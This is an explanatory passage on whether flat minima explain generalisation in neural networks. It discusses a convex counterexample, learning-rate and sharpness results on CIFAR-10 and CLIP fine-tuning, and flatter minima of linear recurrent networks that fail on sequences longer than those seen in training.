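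How well sharpness predicted generalisation depended much more on how far the weights were moved when measuring it than on whether the measure used the largest Hessian eigenvalue or the sum of the eigenvalues. Larger movements often gave much better predictions, while curvature at a single point could fail to predict generalisation. This weakens the link with learning rates, because the threshold 2/η limits curvature at the minimum, not how the loss rises further away.

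### Flatness does not guarantee generalisation

A flat minimum can generalise badly even when the loss is convex. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove this with a model that has 2ⁿ weights wᵢ, one extra weight u and only n training examples. Each example is a random list z of zeros and ones, and its loss is

f = ½ [√(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + u²) − ρ]₊²

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero and ρ is at most ½. A weight wᵢ affects the loss only on examples where zᵢ = 1. If zeros and ones are equally likely, any particular weight has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of never affecting the training loss. Since there are 2ⁿ such weights, there is about a 63% chance that at least one never does.

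Setting that weight to 1 and all the others to zero gives zero training loss. The loss stays zero when the weights move by up to ρ in any direction, so the minimum is perfectly flat. But on new examples the weight matters half the time, and the loss is then ½(1 − ρ)².

If instead u = ρ and every wᵢ = 0, the loss is zero on every possible example. This minimum is sharp because any increase in u raises the loss.

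The flat solution at zero also generalises perfectly, so flatness does no harm here, but it doesn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Schliserman and colleagues also construct cases in which methods designed to find flat minima generalise badly, although ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally in this setting. These are worst cases and need a very large number of weights, more than a million for 20 training examples in the model above.

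In some models, flatness does imply good generalisation. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, cite theoretical evidence of this from Ding and colleagues (2024) in low-rank matrix recovery, and from Qiao and colleagues (2024) and Liang and colleagues (2025 and 2026) in two-layer networks.

The two-weight model suggests how such results can be consistent with the rescaling objection. The slope of its function is ab, and its sharpness, a² + b², is at least 2|ab|. Rescaling can make even a gentle function look sharp, but it can't reduce the sharpness below 2|ab|. At a minimum that is stable at learning rate η, the slope is therefore at most 1/η. A limit on sharpness can thus rule out steep functions, which helps if the true function is gentle.

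### Is flatness the cause?

Andriushchenko and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that flatness is a side effect. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, changing the learning rate could alter both sharpness and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. When augmentation also varies, accuracy changes for reasons that sharpness does not capture, and the correlation breaks down. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that batch size, momentum and weight decay can also change the noise in SGD, so studies that vary these settings may largely be measuring the same effect.

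*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that adding regularisation often led to both sharper minima and better test results. It interprets sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, and argues that some tasks require a complex function.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on the loss at nearby points where it is higher, often improves accuracy. The same paper found that the method could improve results even when it increased sharpness, so the improvement may not be direct evidence that flatness helps. Cheng and colleagues make a related point about weight decay, which penalises large weights. It often helps training, but the size of the weights is not always a reliable guide to which of two trained networks generalises better.

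A large learning rate can also help when flatness cannot be the reason, as in Nakkiran's two-parameter example, where the curvature is the same everywhere.

Flatness can increase while accuracy falls. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. In theory, rescaling does not affect this measure, but it can affect the approximation they used in the experiments. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a batch size of 128.

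| Learning rate | Fisher-weighted sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

When the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1, sharpness fell by three quarters and accuracy fell by 20 points. Each rate was run only once, and Ahmed and colleagues say that the network did not converge properly at 0.1. It may therefore never have reached a minimum, in which case the run is little evidence about flat minima. It does show that low measured sharpness can be a symptom of failed training.

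Ahmed and colleagues ran their batch-size experiment three times per setting and left out the highest learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 32 gave a third of the sharpness that 128 did, but accuracy was lower, at 77.3% against 80.3%. Incomplete training may again partly explain the lower accuracy. They also derive a bound on the gap between test and training loss, and say it favours flat minima. As printed, the bound has sharpness in the denominator, so it gets looser as a minimum gets flatter and cannot support that conclusion.

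### Losing features from earlier training

A large learning rate can hurt when the starting weights are already good. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on a much larger set of images and captions, and 71 classifiers fine-tuned from it on ImageNet. They tested all 72 models on ImageNet photographs and on altered versions of the task, such as classifying sketches and artistic renderings.

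On the altered versions, flatter classifiers consistently had higher error, and error was also higher with larger fine-tuning learning rates. Smaller rates change CLIP's original features less, and those features work better on unfamiliar kinds of image because they were learned from more varied data. The learning rate could therefore explain both the flatness and the higher error here. A large rate can still help when training from random weights, where there are no useful features to preserve.

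### Flatter minima that fail on longer sequences

The clearest case of harm comes from Kamber and Parhi, who removed sampling noise and nearly every other difference between the minima. They studied a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it has read in a hidden state h. Its task is to predict the next item:

hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ

ŷₖ₊₁ = W₃hₖ₊₁

Here yₖ is the current item and ŷₖ₊₁ the prediction. The hidden state starts at zero, so each prediction is a weighted sum of everything read so far:

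ŷₖ₊₁ = M₀yₖ + M₁yₖ₋₁ + … + Mₖy₀, with Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂

If training covers T predictions per sequence, the loss depends only on the first T matrices, M₀ to M_{T−1}. The loss is quadratic in these matrices, and with enough varied data, only one set of them minimises it. The hidden state has 128 dimensions, more than enough for the network to reach that minimum. Every global minimum of the network therefore has the same first T matrices and makes the same predictions within the training length, on both training and new sequences.

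Beyond that length, the minima can differ without limit. Suppose T = 1 and all the weights are single numbers. The training loss then depends only on the product of W₂ and W₃, so W₁ can take any value. The influence of an old item gradually fades if W₁ is 0.9, but grows about 14,000-fold over 100 more steps if W₁ is 1.1.

Kamber and Parhi generated sequences from a noisy linear system and trained networks on 4, 8 or 16 predictions per sequence. They used full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate until the loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of its exact minimum. They compared the networks with the Kalman predictor, the best possible predictor for this system, on sequences of 10,000 items.

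Runs at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and predicted almost as well as the Kalman predictor. Every run that reached the edge ended in a flatter minimum but failed beyond the training length, where its error either settled at a higher level or grew without limit. Among the runs at the edge, larger learning rates produced larger eigenvalues of W₁ in the directions that affect predictions, and diverging errors grew faster.

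These runs had no sampling noise, so the harm comes from the finite step size. Flatness alone does not explain it, because multiplying W₂ by a constant and dividing W₃ by the same constant can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction at any length.

For each possible size of the largest relevant eigenvalue of W₁, there is a limit to how flat a minimum can be. Kamber and Parhi conjecture that minima with larger eigenvalues can be flatter. If so, a high learning rate would make the minima with small eigenvalues unstable and leave only those with larger ones, whose errors can grow on long sequences.

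The experiments used constant learning rates, so they do not show whether annealing would undo the damage. The practical motivation was Mamba, a family of recurrent language models whose predictions get worse on text longer than their training sequences. Kamber and Parhi confirmed this decline in three versions of Mamba but did not vary the learning rate, so its role in the decline is unknown.

In transformers, by contrast, large learning rates improved performance on sequences longer than those in training, according to a 2022 finding by Anil and colleagues that Kamber and Parhi cite. One possible reason is that a transformer can use earlier items directly. The linear network has to carry them forward by multiplying a hidden state by the same matrix at every step, which turns small differences in W₁ into large errors.
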